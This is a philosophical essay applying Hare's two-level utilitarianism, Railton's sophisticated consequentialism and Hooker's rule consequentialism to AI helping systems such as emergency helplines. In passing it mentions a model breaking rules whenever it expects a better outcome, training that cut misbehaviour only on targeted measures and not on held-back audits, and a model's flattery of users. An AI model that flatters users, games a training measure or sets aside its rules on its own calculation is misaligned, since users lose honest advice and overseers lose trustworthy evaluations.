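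This agrees with Hare's view that the choice between the levels depends on the thinker's powers. For a system that helps many people, though, capacity matters mainly relative to demand. The same model could think carefully about each of three callers during the night but need simple rules the next morning, when thousands call because of a power cut.

### A machine with rules and a calculator

Bauer, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, has proposed a two-level utilitarian machine. It would give priority to established moral rules and use a utility calculator to resolve conflicts between them. Bauer offers this as an alternative to Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's design for an artificial agent based on virtue theory, which they model partly on machine learning. Bauer thinks the two-level machine can have the most important features of the virtuous one, along with further advantages.

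Hooker argued against settling conflicts between rules by calculating utility, partly because people would lose confidence in the rules. Bauer replies that this isn't a problem for a machine, because confidence is irrelevant to it. That seems right about the machine itself, but people who depend on a helping system may need to know that it will keep to its published rules, and they could lose confidence if it often set those rules aside.

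Bauer leaves it to software engineers to decide whether the system should use neural networks to find new rules. A working version would need a limit on how much compute the calculator may use, because otherwise the system could use all its compute on one conflict between rules. It would also need an instruction for what to do if the calculator reaches the limit without an answer.

The calculator would need a measure of utility as well. Hare believed critical thinking could rely on the facts and the logic of moral words, without moral intuitions. Munzer doubts that even the best philosophers can reliably separate their sense of what moral words mean from their moral convictions. Its builders will have to decide, for instance, how many people's minor pains outweigh one person's lost sight, and their answer will affect every conflict the calculator resolves.

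*Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (Serafimova, 2022) compares Bauer's design for an artificial moral agent (AMA) with Howard and Muntean's. Serafimova concludes that both designs raise serious problems, which stem from the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning, and is especially concerned about attempts to reproduce human morality in machines by analogy.

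Hare proposed two levels of moral thinking largely because of how people learn, feel guilt and deceive themselves. A machine may do none of these things in the same way, so his reasons may not all apply to it. But the argument from limited compute applies whether or not the machine thinks anything like a person.

### Can anyone believe in a principle and treat it as a device?

Hare wanted people to hold their principles firmly, unlike the rules of thumb that engineers and navigators use to save time, which nobody feels bad about breaking. In one of his examples, he smuggles a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lies to the border guards. He is sure he ought to lie but still feels guilty, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

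Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, objected in 1988 that a person cannot hold a principle like this and also regard it as a means to good results. Williams described moral reactions as "a way of seeing the situation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who sees a promise as binding cannot also see it as the archangel does, as something that matters only for the preferences it helps to satisfy.

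Williams also thought that the theory misdescribes ordinary morality. According to Star's *Two levels of moral thinking*, Williams held that the more Hare treated people's moral reactions as mere instruments, the less he explained what they think and feel. Star agrees. One way to avoid the conflict is to assign the two levels to different people, with an elite who understand the theory and a public who only follow the rules. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Hare avoided it, as Williams acknowledged, but he then had to fit both levels into one mind.

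Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactical details, the aim of victory and the principles of war all at once. He added that he did his own moral thinking on two levels, so it must be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the comparison for rules of thumb, but Hare had said that moral principles were more than that. A commander who has learned to concentrate his forces will disperse them if that would win the battle, and won't feel guilty about it. The example shows that people can use a rule while remembering what it is for, but not that they can feel guilty about breaking a rule they regard as a tool.

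A machine with separate rules and calculations seems to escape this objection. It can store its rules as instructions and follow them without any view about why they are right. An instruction to serve the most urgent caller does not contradict an estimate that another caller would gain more, because the instruction is not an estimate. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994) considers a similar defence for humans, in which people think at the two levels at different times and so never clearly see the contradiction. It calls this defence "a sort of mystification". A machine doesn't need the mystification, because it will follow its instructions even if its designers tell everyone how both parts work.

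Designers of a two-level system still have to decide when calculation can override the rules. If it can do so whenever it finds a better outcome, the rules give no protection against its mistakes, and the system has to keep calculating to look for such outcomes. If calculation is allowed only in certain circumstances, the system will sometimes follow a rule when calculation would have found something better. Hare accepted the equivalent limitation for people, because an educator could train them to do the right thing in rare cases only by adding exceptions that might mislead them in more common ones.

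The two parts are also harder to separate in a language model, because the same network interprets the rules and reasons about the case. A developer who tells the model that a rule is only a means to the best outcome gives it a reason to break the rule whenever it expects a better outcome from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people when it describes a mere rule of thumb as "a paper shield against temptation". Something like Williams's objection therefore still applies to a model that follows rules by reasoning about them, though the worry is now that the model may not keep to the rules. A developer could avoid this by having a separate program order the queue before the model sees it.

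### How often the rules run out

Kevin McDonough, who writes on education, thinks that bringing people up on Hare's theory would miseducate them. Hare expected principles to conflict rarely, but McDonough points out that Hare's own example, a promise to the children that clashes with an unexpected visitor, is quite ordinary. If that counts as a conflict of principles, people will have to think critically all the time.

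Many principles also take judgement to apply. "Be kind to your friends" needs more interpretation than a promise to return a book today, because it leaves open what kindness requires. McDonough tells of a judge in a sexual assault trial who dismissed a child's testimony because the child claimed to have suffered the abuse "millions of times". The judge applied a usually sensible rule, to distrust exaggeration, without considering how children talk. A helping system that gave low priority to exaggerated messages could make the same mistake with a frightened caller.

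McDonough argues that people who have to think critically so often will keep facing conflicts between the two levels. Hare discusses a parent who escapes from a burning plane and can go back for either their own child or a surgeon who would save many lives. He expects a well-brought-up parent to save the child, even if critical thinking would favour the surgeon. McDonough objects that such an upbringing trains people to do what is wrong by their own theory. The word "schizophrenic" in the title refers loosely to this split. Hare later conceded that almost every act helps form the agent's habits, and that people would therefore end up applying critical thinking to nearly all their acts to some degree. McDonough concludes that they have to be archangel and prole at once.

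An AI system can keep its rules and calculations separate without internal conflict, but the calculations still use compute. Suppose that helping someone takes one unit of compute and resolving a difficulty with the rules takes two more. If 1% of requests raise a difficulty, the system can help about 98 people with 100 units. If half do, it can help only 50, and the calculations would have to double the average benefit per person to match what the rules alone would achieve by helping 100.

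McDonough's point about judgement is a particular problem for the rule "serve the most urgent request first", because the system has to assess every request to find out which is most urgent. Serving people in order of arrival requires only their arrival times. The urgency rule saves much compute only if the system can judge urgency from something easy to detect, such as a mention of chest pain, but then it will miss an urgent caller who mentions only a numb arm and an aching jaw.

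McDonough prefers Aristotle's view that rules are like crutches for beginners. People with mature judgement can do without them because they have learned to see what a situation requires, which nobody can fully write down as rules. A trained model may have comparable judgement. After enough examples, it might recognise an urgent message without consulting a list of symptoms or predicting what would happen to each person in the queue. This could take little compute when the message arrives, but the developer would already have paid for the training and would find the model's judgement harder to check than a written rule.

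## Railton's sophisticated consequentialist: dispositions to help without calculating

Someone who helps people out of good judgement, without consulting rules or working out consequences, can still be a consequentialist. Railton defended this view in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) by distinguishing two kinds of consequentialism. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever people have a choice, they should try to work out which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the available one that would in fact most promote the good, however the agent came to choose it.

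A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to meeting the objective standard but not to any particular way of deciding. Railton compares such a person to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. The player follows a professional's advice and learns to care about the game itself. He plays better, enjoys it more and stops thinking about victory on every shot. He still wants to win, and he would have dropped the new approach if it had made him play worse.

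A sophisticated consequentialist need not aim at the best outcome in each act, but would change how they live if it were not compatible with the best outcomes. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition because it concerns what the agent would do if things were different. He admits that people can only try to meet it.

It is not obvious how such a condition could operate. If it were simply a strong desire to have useful dispositions, the agent would keep acting on that desire and overriding everything else. Chappell (2017), in *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, suggests reading the condition as a background monitor that shapes what people want but never itself produces an act. In Chappell's example, a woman who wants a happy life answers a distraught friend's call at 3 a.m. because she cares about the friend. The monitor would intervene only if it became clear that the friendship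 as a whole was making her life worse.

### Helping at once in an emergency

In some emergencies, the best outcome requires people to act before they have time to compare consequences. Railton thinks a sophisticated consequentialist therefore has reason to develop a disposition to help at once when an emergency is obvious. (Similar dispositions about how long to think are his answer to the regress that Bales discussed.)

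A disposition to help without calculating will almost certainly lead to some acts that are worse than those deliberation would have produced. A passer-by who drags a driver out of a crashed car may injure the driver's spine, and might have foreseen this risk with a moment's thought. People can learn to pause when they notice signs that prompt help could go wrong, but Railton points out that such refinements have their own drawbacks. He thinks nobody can develop a disposition to act promptly in exactly the cases where promptness is best.

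Suppose a helpline receives 100 emergency messages. In 90, the obvious response is correct, and it does 10 units of good if the system sends it at once but only 6 if the system deliberates first. In the other 10, the obvious response is useless, but deliberation would find one that does 6 units of good. The developer could also add a quick check that catches half of these 10 and never raises a false alarm, but delays the response to everyone else.

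| Disposition | Total good |
|---|---|
| Always deliberate | 600 |
| Always help at once | 900 |
| Check first, losing 0.5 units per person to delay | 882.5 |
| Check first, losing 0.1 units per person to delay | 920.5 |
| Deliberate in exactly the right cases, at no cost | 960 |

The check is worth adding only if each person loses less than about 0.32 units from the delay. If the only available check causes a greater loss, helping at once is the best disposition the developer can give the system, even though it fails ten people in every hundred. Someone who reviewed only those ten cases would find that deliberation would have helped in every one, and might wrongly conclude that the system should always deliberate.

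Like Hare, Railton warns that the total of a disposition's gains and losses matters more than how often it leads to right acts. If the obvious response to each of the ten misleading messages did 50 units of harm, helping at once would still be the best act in 90 of 100 cases. But its total would fall to 400, below the 600 from always deliberating and the 632.5 from the slower check.

Deliberation can also do harm even when there is enough time for it. Railton mentions a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of concentrating. These cases depend on human psychology and may have no equivalent in an AI system, whereas the emergency case depends only on a shortage of time.

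### Juan, Linda and the well

The emergency helper doesn't know at the time which acts are mistakes, but Railton goes on to describe a man, Juan, who does. Juan and his wife Linda live apart and normally see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed and harried, so he plans an extra trip. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose the well would do more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could write the cheque if he tried, but he goes to see Linda.

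Railton calls the trip wrong because a better act was available. But Juan would have stayed at home only if he were less devoted to Linda, and that might have made him more cynical and self-centred, so that he did less good over his whole life. If so, he ought to have the character he has, even though it sometimes leads him to do wrong knowingly.

Railton's argument depends on which of the characters open to Juan would lead to the best acts over time. It doesn't depend on whether staying at home once would change his character, since Railton assumes that it wouldn't. He allows that if a single exception would destroy a valuable disposition, the exception might not be right.

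Robert Adams had suggested instead that people have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand of them. Railton rejects this, as he rejects rule consequentialism, because such a conscience may sometimes demand an act with a worse outcome. Calling Juan's trip wrong also has a practical advantage. If Juan calls it right, he has no reason to regret that the well was not built or to wonder whether he could be a good husband and still send more money. Likewise, an operator who counts the ten failures in every hundred messages as errors knows how much a better check would be worth.

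Many people will still feel that visiting Linda is right. Railton suggests that they may be reacting to the kind of person who would stay at home and write a cheque. He later found some support for this in informal classroom polls of his students, which he describes in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). About 80% said one should divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but about 75% said one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Most said they would not trust a roommate less for diverting the trolley, whereas 70% to 80% would trust one less for pushing the man. However, the students may have distrusted the roommate because they already thought the act was wrong.

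Juan's defence also assumes that people do less good when they give up close relationships. This may not be true even of all humans. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, mentions the campaigner Ralph Nader, who reportedly had very few close relationships and worked for the common good for more than 50 years without burning out. An AI system that cannot burn out has even less need of a relationship like Juan's with Linda to keep doing good.

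A weaker version of the argument does apply to AI, because training that changes one disposition can change others. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training models to avoid risk also made all of them more inclined to prefer short-term rewards. Similarly, training a model to leave a distressed caller whenever someone else would gain slightly more might also make it abandon callers it should have stayed with. The best model a developer can produce could therefore be one that occasionally stays too long.

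### What would count as a disposition in a trained model

In a 2020 paper, Railton proposes that machines learn to respond to what matters ethically much as children do, by observing people and trying to predict what will happen next. He doubts that developers can program ethics in as principles, because situations vary so much that rules can only be rules of thumb. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly favours good values and judgement over strict rules in general. It favours rules where errors would be so severe that predictability is crucial, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, and where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

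In a trained model, a disposition to help promptly would be a tendency to do so across many situations, including some unlike its training examples. A quick reply to one emergency would not show that the model had this disposition. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined dozens of models' self-descriptions and behaviour in tasks, and concluded that their apparent profiles largely result from how they are measured. A developer should therefore vary the wording, the emergency and the setting before concluding that a model has a stable disposition.

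Examples of good behaviour may not be enough to create a disposition to help. Researchers at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that such examples were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked better. Training also takes compute. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Google's Gemma model did not improve until it had trained on more than about two million tokens.

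The counterfactual condition is harder to apply to a model. A model could meet it by changing its behaviour, or stopping to ask for advice, when it learned that its usual way of helping was doing harm. Railton wants machines to be able to suspend a goal for such reasons. He accepts that this ability is dangerous in highly capable systems, but thinks lacking it would be more dangerous. Alternatively, the developer could monitor the results and retrain the model when they were bad. The commitment to good outcomes would then belong to the developer, and the model would be more like the emergency disposition than like the person who has it.

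An evaluator cannot tell from ordinary behaviour alone whether a model meets the condition. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had learned from beforehand. Two models might therefore both help promptly today, although only one would stop if prompt help began to do harm. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to create that situation, for instance by showing each model good evidence that its usual advice about a common poison was dangerous.

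The evaluator also needs tests that do not resemble the training. Researchers at Anthropic describe training that reduced misbehaviour on the targeted measure but brought no improvement on audits they had held back. A developer who relied on the first result would have thought the model much safer than it was. Outside evaluators with their own tests are less likely to make this mistake.

People too have to decide how often to check. Woodcock argues that consequentialists who apply the counterfactual condition too often will be back to calculating, while those who apply it too rarely will keep doing clearly harmful things. He discusses Elinor Mason's suggestion of applying it only to their general disposition to have friends. Robert Card objected that someone whose friend was drawing them into crime could then drop that friend only by giving up friendship altogether. Woodcock concludes that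 people have to estimate a middle course, and that no simple formula will determine it for them.

Checking every reply from a helping system would use compute on every request. If the operator checked only whether the model did more good than harm overall, the model could keep giving bad advice about poisons as long as its other advice was good. A middle course would be to check each kind of request separately, so the operator could correct the advice on poisons without changing the rest.

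### How the view differs from Hare's

Hare and Railton agree that a person with the best upbringing will sometimes do the wrong thing. Hare's parent, who saves their own child from the burning plane and leaves the surgeon, is much like Juan. Hare and Railton differ more over what such a person wants. Chappell (2023), in *The Alienation Objection*, explains that followers of a multi-level view like Hare's can use rules as a strategy while their ultimate goals remain utilitarian. Sophisticated utilitarians also adopt other goals for their own sake when this has good results. Juan wants Linda to be happy because he loves her, not because he is applying a principle about how to treat one's wife. The distinction is not sharp, though, since Hare also wanted people to feel bound by their principles.

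Hare uses critical thinking for particular tasks, such as choosing principles and resolving conflicts between them. Railton treats it as an empirical question which ways of deciding people should use, and when. A designer who followed Hare would build something like Bauer's machine, with rules and a calculator. A designer who followed Railton could choose that design, rules alone, or a trained model with no explicit rules, whichever did the most good.

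Chappell objects to this freedom. Suppose a demon will torture innocent people unless a utilitarian comes to want them to suffer. A sophisticated utilitarian would acquire that desire, but a good utilitarian should hardly have it. Chappell therefore distinguishes dispositions worth having because of the acts they lead to from those worth having for other reasons. Developers face a milder version of the problem. A model's tendency to flatter users might make its advice worse but bring in money for more chips, and so help more people.

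### Must a moral theory be one that people can openly teach?

Railton also imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to make everyone forget consequentialism. Some philosophers would count this against consequentialism because they think a moral theory must meet a publicity condition. Roughly, people must always be able to recognise the true theory and teach it openly without violating it.

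Railton replies that requiring a moral theory to be openly teachable begs the question, because it would exempt the act of teaching a theory from being judged by its consequences. He also doesn't see how this requirement could follow from the social nature of morality, since insisting on a way of making decisions regardless of its effects on people seems detached from human concerns. Defenders of the requirement might say that a theory people can't teach openly could lead to manipulation. Railton answers that any way of making decisions could do so in some circumstances, and imagines another demon who increases manipulation whenever people follow Kant's categorical imperative.

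This is a good reply to the claim that a theory nobody should teach cannot be true. But it does little to justify secrecy about a real AI system, because there is no demon and secrecy has consequences. If callers don't know that a helpline sends the obvious response at once, they won't think to mention that they have already tried it. Outside evaluators will also find it harder to test a disposition that the developer has not described. By Railton's standard, a developer should usually publish how a system decides whom to help.

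### Would the condition spoil the relationship?

Railton designed the sophisticated consequentialist partly to answer the worry that consequentialists would be cold toward the people they love. He describes another husband, John, who says he looks after his wife because people should help when they are specially placed to do so, and he knows her needs best. She might well be hurt to hear this. Juan simply says that he loves Linda. He gives a consequentialist reason only when a friend asks about needier people, saying that the world is better when couples can have a relationship like theirs.

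Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton's account doesn't remove the problem of alienation, because the conditions that govern a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is. If Juan would leave Linda whenever leaving did more good, the marriage is less than she thinks, even if he never considers leaving.

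Railton partly anticipated this. He points out that people can love both a spouse and a child for their own sake, although at most one of those commitments can come first when they conflict. A commitment can therefore have conditions and still be genuine, so critics need to show that this particular condition would destroy it. Woodcock is not persuaded that the condition rules out friendship in principle, but thinks it might end a great many friendships in practice, because the time and money that well-off people spend on friends could usually do more good for strangers in dire need.

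Much of the objection doesn't apply when everyone who needs help is a stranger, because it concerns the special treatment that friends expect from each other. Someone who writes to a helpline has no such claim to be helped before a needier stranger. Emergency patients know that staff may leave them for someone in greater danger, and few would call that a betrayal. They may still want staff to care about them as individuals, but *The Alienation Objection* argues that utilitarians can do this, since overall well-being matters only because each person matters.

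The objection matters more when the help is long-term. Railton's 2020 paper mentions systems that could provide companionship and health monitoring for an elderly person at home. Someone who had talked to such a system every evening for a year might think of it as a friend, and be hurt to learn that it would stop talking to them as soon as its compute could do more good elsewhere. The operator could promise each person a fixed amount of time, but the promise would reassure people only if the operator kept it even on evenings when breaking it would do more good.

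## Rule consequentialism: rules that settle what is right

Under Railton's standard, an operator acts wrongly by keeping such a promise on an evening when breaking it would do more good, even if operators who keep their promises do more good over the years. Rule consequentialists can say that the operator acts rightly, because they judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker finds an early statement of this view in George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that people should be guided by the good of mankind when they frame moral rules, but by the rules when they act.

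In Hooker's version, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalized it. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

To internalize a rule is to accept it and be disposed to follow it. Hooker counts all the effects of internalizing a code, because people who accept a rule may feel safer or more anxious before anybody acts on it. He judges codes by their expected value because it would be ridiculous to blame people for missing what nobody could foresee. In his example, a society relaxes its rules about sex so that consenting adults can have more pleasure, and an unforeseen disease spreads as a result. If two codes tie, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* favours the one closer to conventional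 morality, since social change often has unexpected and mostly bad effects.

### Using rules to decide and using them to judge

Hooker imagines an employee whose boss asks whether they left work early the day before. Nobody saw them go, so a lie would almost certainly succeed, while the truth would annoy the boss. Suppose lying has the higher expected value. Act and rule consequentialists both recommend a decision procedure that includes a rule against lying. The employee follows that rule and tells the truth.

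The act consequentialist has to say that the employee used the right procedure but did the wrong thing. Whether to blame the employee depends separately on whether blame would do any good. Hooker grants that these answers are consistent but finds them "extremely counterintuitive", because someone could deserve blame for a right act chosen by the recommended procedure. A rule consequentialist would say that the employee was right to tell the truth.

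The difference affects what counts as an error for a helping system. Suppose the best code has the system serve people in order of arrival, and one day the tenth caller would have gained far more than the first. Railton would count helping the first caller as an error. A rule consequentialist would not, but could still record the case as evidence that the code needs changing.

Act consequentialists also recommend to each agent the procedure that would do the most good if that agent used it, so a fast model and a slow one might need different procedures. Hooker instead uses his test to choose one code for everybody.

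### Four reasons to decide by rules

Hooker gives four reasons why people should not make everyday moral decisions by calculating expected value. One is that they often don't know all their options, what each might lead to, how good or bad the results would be, or how likely they are. An AI system has similar gaps, particularly about individual callers. But it can use a rough estimate where a fact is missing, so ignorance counts against calculating only when the estimates lead to worse choices than a rule would.

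Another reason is the time it takes to gather information and calculate. Hooker's example is a choice between two inexpensive bicycles for getting to work. They probably differ little in value, but each day without one means an extra 45 minutes of walking. After 60 working days of research, he would have lost 45 hours. This reason applies fully to AI systems, with compute in place of time. By itself, though, it doesn't favour rules over metered deliberation, because a metered system would have bought one of the bicycles on the first day. Hooker is arguing against a procedure that consists only of full calculation.

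People are also biased. They underestimate the harm their choices do to others, and Hooker points out that most believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. Different people favour different interests, though, so their errors may partly cancel out. Training can bias an AI system too, and if a model underestimates the needs of one kind of caller, every copy of it will do the same, so these errors won't cancel out. A written rule can contain the same bias, but people can read the rule and object to it.

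Hooker's last reason is the need for assurance. If people knew that everybody decided by calculating, and that everybody's calculations were biased in their own favour, they would expect others to lie, steal and break promises whenever it seemed for the best. They would spend more on protecting themselves and cooperate less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists D. H. Hodgson and John Harsanyi among the philosophers who thought trust would break down, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who thought it would not.

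A machine without selfish motives gives people less reason for this kind of distrust, but breaking promises can still waste its compute. Suppose a helpline promises to call 50 people back within ten minutes, and these people know it will drop any of them if somebody else would gain slightly more. Many will ring again to be safe. If all 50 do, and each repeat call takes 0.1 units of compute, the helpline loses five of its 100 units. It could avoid this by counting how each broken promise affects later callers' trust, but that effect is hard to estimate one case at a time. The need to assure people is therefore a reason for fixed rules even in a system that decides well how long to deliberate.

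### The cost of getting people to accept a rule

Internalization costs are the time, effort and distress involved in teaching rules and coming to accept them. They rise with the number and complexity of the rules, because people have to remember the rules and not confuse them. They also rise as the rules become more demanding, because people have to overcome their own inclinations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two codes. Code A is simple and undemanding, and is worth n once people accept it. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and is worth n + 5. Teaching the codes reduces Code A's value by 1 and Code B's by 7, leaving n − 1 and n − 2. Code A is therefore better overall, although Code B would do more good once people accepted it.

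When Hooker compares moral codes, he counts only the effort of teaching them to children who do not yet have one. If he also counted the effort of getting adults to give up their old rules, a racist society's attachment to its rules would be a reason to keep them, and the best code for Mississippi in the 1960s might have differed from the best code for Michigan.

Children start out caring mainly about themselves, so a rule that demanded large and repeated sacrifices for strangers would take a great deal of effort to teach. It might also do harm if people accepted it. Many utilitarians since Sidgwick have thought that people cannot care strongly about everyone, so making them impartial would leave them with only weak concern for anyone, including their own children. At some point, the effort and harm involved in making people more impartial outweigh the benefit.

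Hooker therefore proposes a limited aid rule, under which people should, over time, help those in greater need, especially the worst off, even if their total sacrifice is significant. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes his condition that sacrifices count "aggregately not iteratively". Someone who considered each request for £50 separately would always find the sacrifice small compared with a life, and would keep giving until they were poor. Under Hooker's rule, they add up their sacrifices over a lifetime and are not required to give more once the total is significant. Hooker leaves "significant" vague because he thinks a precise limit would be too inflexible.

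### Would the best code for AI demand more aid?

Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, explain that internalization costs recur because each generation of infants is about as selfish as the last. They exclude future generations whose natures have changed through genetic engineering "or some other technological breakthrough". Another of Hooker's formulations excludes generations after any development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to internalize. These exclusions suggest that the limit on aid depends partly on how hard people are to teach.

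A developer can train a model once and then copy it, which can change which code is better. Suppose the figures for Codes A and B apply to each learner. If ten people each learn a code, its learning cost counts ten times, and Code A is better, with a total of 10n − 10 against 10n − 20 for Code B. If a developer trains one model and makes ten copies, the cost counts only once, and Code B is better, with 10n + 43 against 10n − 1 for Code A.

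However, copying doesn't reduce the compute needed to apply a rule. If Code B's extra complexity uses compute worth more than 4.4 per copy, Code A is again the better code. A more demanding rule need not take more compute to apply, because a rule to spend 80% of compute on people in severe need is no harder to apply than a rule to spend 20%. A model also doesn't start with an infant's selfishness to overcome. Easy copying therefore favours more demanding rules more clearly than more complicated ones.

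Developers still have to train each new model, and they replace models often. Training a model to give more aid could also change its other dispositions. Other people bear the sacrifice too, such as the operator who pays for the chips and the customers who have to wait. A helpline that used all its compute on the neediest people in the world might lose the income that pays for next year's compute. The best code would require less than this in order to protect future help, not to spare the system, and that reason matters for whether the limit is a prerogative.

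Hooker's principle may not allow a separate code for machines, since he assumes that at least the basic moral rules are the same for everyone. If people and AI systems had to share one aid rule, the difficulty of teaching it to children would limit how much aid it required from machines, however easily machines could learn it. But a shared code could include a rule that applies only to machines, just as Hooker's code includes a rule about parents' responsibility for their own children. Children could learn that such a rule exists without having to make the sacrifices it requires. With such a rule, the best code would probably require more aid from AI systems than from people.

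### The disaster clause

Hooker's code also contains an overriding rule to prevent disaster. If someone can reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent an accident only by taking Hooker's car without permission, they should take it. The rule applies only when the stakes are very high, so it does not let people break other rules whenever they could do slightly more good.

How bad must an outcome be to count as a disaster? Leonard Kahn imagines a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should clearly lie. But if the number of Londoners falls by one at a time, it seems the threat must at some point stop being a disaster. Kahn thinks there is an exact number at which this happens, and that it depends on whether allowing everyone to lie in such a case would do more good than forbidding it.

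Woollard replies that what counts as a disaster depends on the rule. Preventing one death can justify breaking a promise but not cutting off somebody's legs. Even for a single rule, Woollard doubts that the best code would specify an exact number of victims, because people would find it hard to learn a number for every situation and to believe that one victim more or less determined whether they could break the rule. In some hard cases, breaking the rule would be neither definitely permitted nor definitely forbidden, and regret might be more appropriate than blame.

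A computer can easily store exact numbers. Woollard accepts that precise limits are sometimes useful. A motorway speed limit, for example, helps people avoid dangerous driving and makes penalties fairer. The torture case is different because few people ever face such a choice. A helpline that takes thousands of calls a day may face similar choices regularly, so its code might well set a threshold. It could allow the system to break a promise to call back only when somebody else's estimated risk of death is above 1%. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but the system would treat callers consistently.

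Starvation is a disaster, so the disaster clause could also be extremely demanding. Hooker therefore limits it in the same way as the aid rule. Robert Noggle objected that someone who has already reached the limit would then be allowed to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep their clothes clean.

Woollard agrees with Noggle and proposes two duties in place of a single limit. People should contribute regularly to those in continuing need, and should make substantial sacrifices in a crisis that involves them personally, for example because they are nearby, have met the victim, or are the only ones who can help. Alice must therefore save the child, however much she has given to charity. The second duty doesn't demand too much of most people, because they rarely face such a crisis.

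An emergency helpline faces unusual cases all day, because every caller has contacted it personally and some have nobody else to turn to. Woollard allows people who face such cases repeatedly to say that they have sacrificed enough, but a helpline could hardly say this to a caller because it had already helped several others. Woollard's distinction therefore deals well with Alice but does little to limit what a helping system should do.

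Limited compute can keep a system from preventing every disaster, as when 300 callers are in danger and it can help only 100. Hooker and Fletcher write that when every option is a disaster, the rule to prevent disaster requires preventing the bigger one. Finding out which is bigger takes compute, so the code of rules for an emergency service needs another rule about whom to help first.

### Should anyone follow the rules though the heavens fall?

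Critics have long accused rule consequentialists of rule worship, that is, of being willing to follow rules even when the results would be obviously disastrous. Railton's version of this objection is that rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them could have terrible results where people do not accept them. He thinks that following such rules "though the heavens fall" is no more plausible than doing justice though the heavens fall.

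The disaster clause answers this objection when following the rule would be disastrous, but not when it would merely be bad. Richard Arneson asked why following a rule is wrong when it leads to disaster but not when it leads to near disaster. Hooker can reply that nobody could rely on promises if people broke them whenever they expected a better result. This is a good reason to teach a stricter rule, but it is less clear why someone acts wrongly by breaking that rule when they are certain of a better result and nobody will ever find out.

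Some critics call the theory incoherent because it selects rules for their good consequences and then forbids acts that would have better consequences than following the rules. Hooker replies that a rule consequentialist need not aim to do the most good. He gives the example of Sue, who wants to act in ways that are impartially defensible and thinks rule consequentialism gives the best account of impartially justified rules. He defends the theory by arguing that it matches and explains people's moral convictions better than its rivals do. His reply removes the contradiction for people who share Sue's aim. An operator who wants only to do the most good has reason to use Hooker's rules, but not to think they determine what is right.

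### Would the rules collapse into case-by-case decisions?

One objection to rule consequentialists is that, if they choose rules for their consequences, they should add an exception wherever following a rule would lead to a worse result. With enough exceptions, their code would require the same acts as act consequentialism. Another version is that the best code would contain only one rule, to maximize the good.

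Hooker's answer to both is that people have to internalize the code. Endless exceptions would be too hard to teach, and would tempt people to believe that one applied whenever that suited them. A single rule to maximize the good would make everyone calculate what to do, which would bring back the problems of ignorance, effort, bias and distrust.

This answer is weaker for machines, which may not be tempted to misuse exceptions, but checking for an exception still uses compute. Suppose an exception changes the system's choice in one case out of 200 and does 4 units more good in that case. It adds an average of 0.02 units per case, so it should be in the code only if checking for it reduces the good done per case by less than that. As long as checking reduces the good done at all, the best code will sometimes require an act that isn't the best one available.

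The code may still collapse into metered deliberation. "Think until another step would cost more than it is expected to gain, then act" is also a rule, and perhaps a machine could internalize it. If that rule had the best consequences, rule consequentialism would require AI systems to decide case by case. Because the rule already accounts for the cost of deliberation, opponents would need a different objection, such as that people could not rely on such a system or that its copies would make too many of the same mistakes.

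### When others do not accept the rules

A code that would work well if almost everyone accepted it may work badly if they don't. *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (Hooker, 2026) discusses this kind of worry as the charge of utopianism.

Hooker tests each code by supposing that about 90% of people accept it. If everyone accepted and always followed the code, the best one would leave out rules about punishment, because they would have no use. Ninety percent is close enough to everyone to treat morality as something people share, but leaves enough wrongdoers for the code to need rules about them. Critics find the figure arbitrary. The Stanford entry adds Holly Smith's point that which code is best also depends on whether the other 10% accept a very similar code or ones that conflict sharply with it.

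Michael Ridge proposed averaging a code's value over every level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher object that one unusual result could then determine which code is best. In their simplified example, one code is worth 100 whether everyone, half the population or only 1% accepts it. Another is worth 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at the other two levels. The second code has the higher average, 101, even though it is worse at both lower levels.

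Other rule consequentialists judge a moral code by the effects of teaching it to everyone, regardless of how many people accept it. This test suits AI systems well, because a developer controls how a model is trained but cannot be sure what it will learn.

The level of acceptance is much less uncertain in a population of identical copies. If one copy has internalized a rule, the others have too, although different operator instructions may still make them behave differently. The developer can choose a code assuming that every copy will accept it, and add rules for dealing with dishonest callers and other companies' systems.

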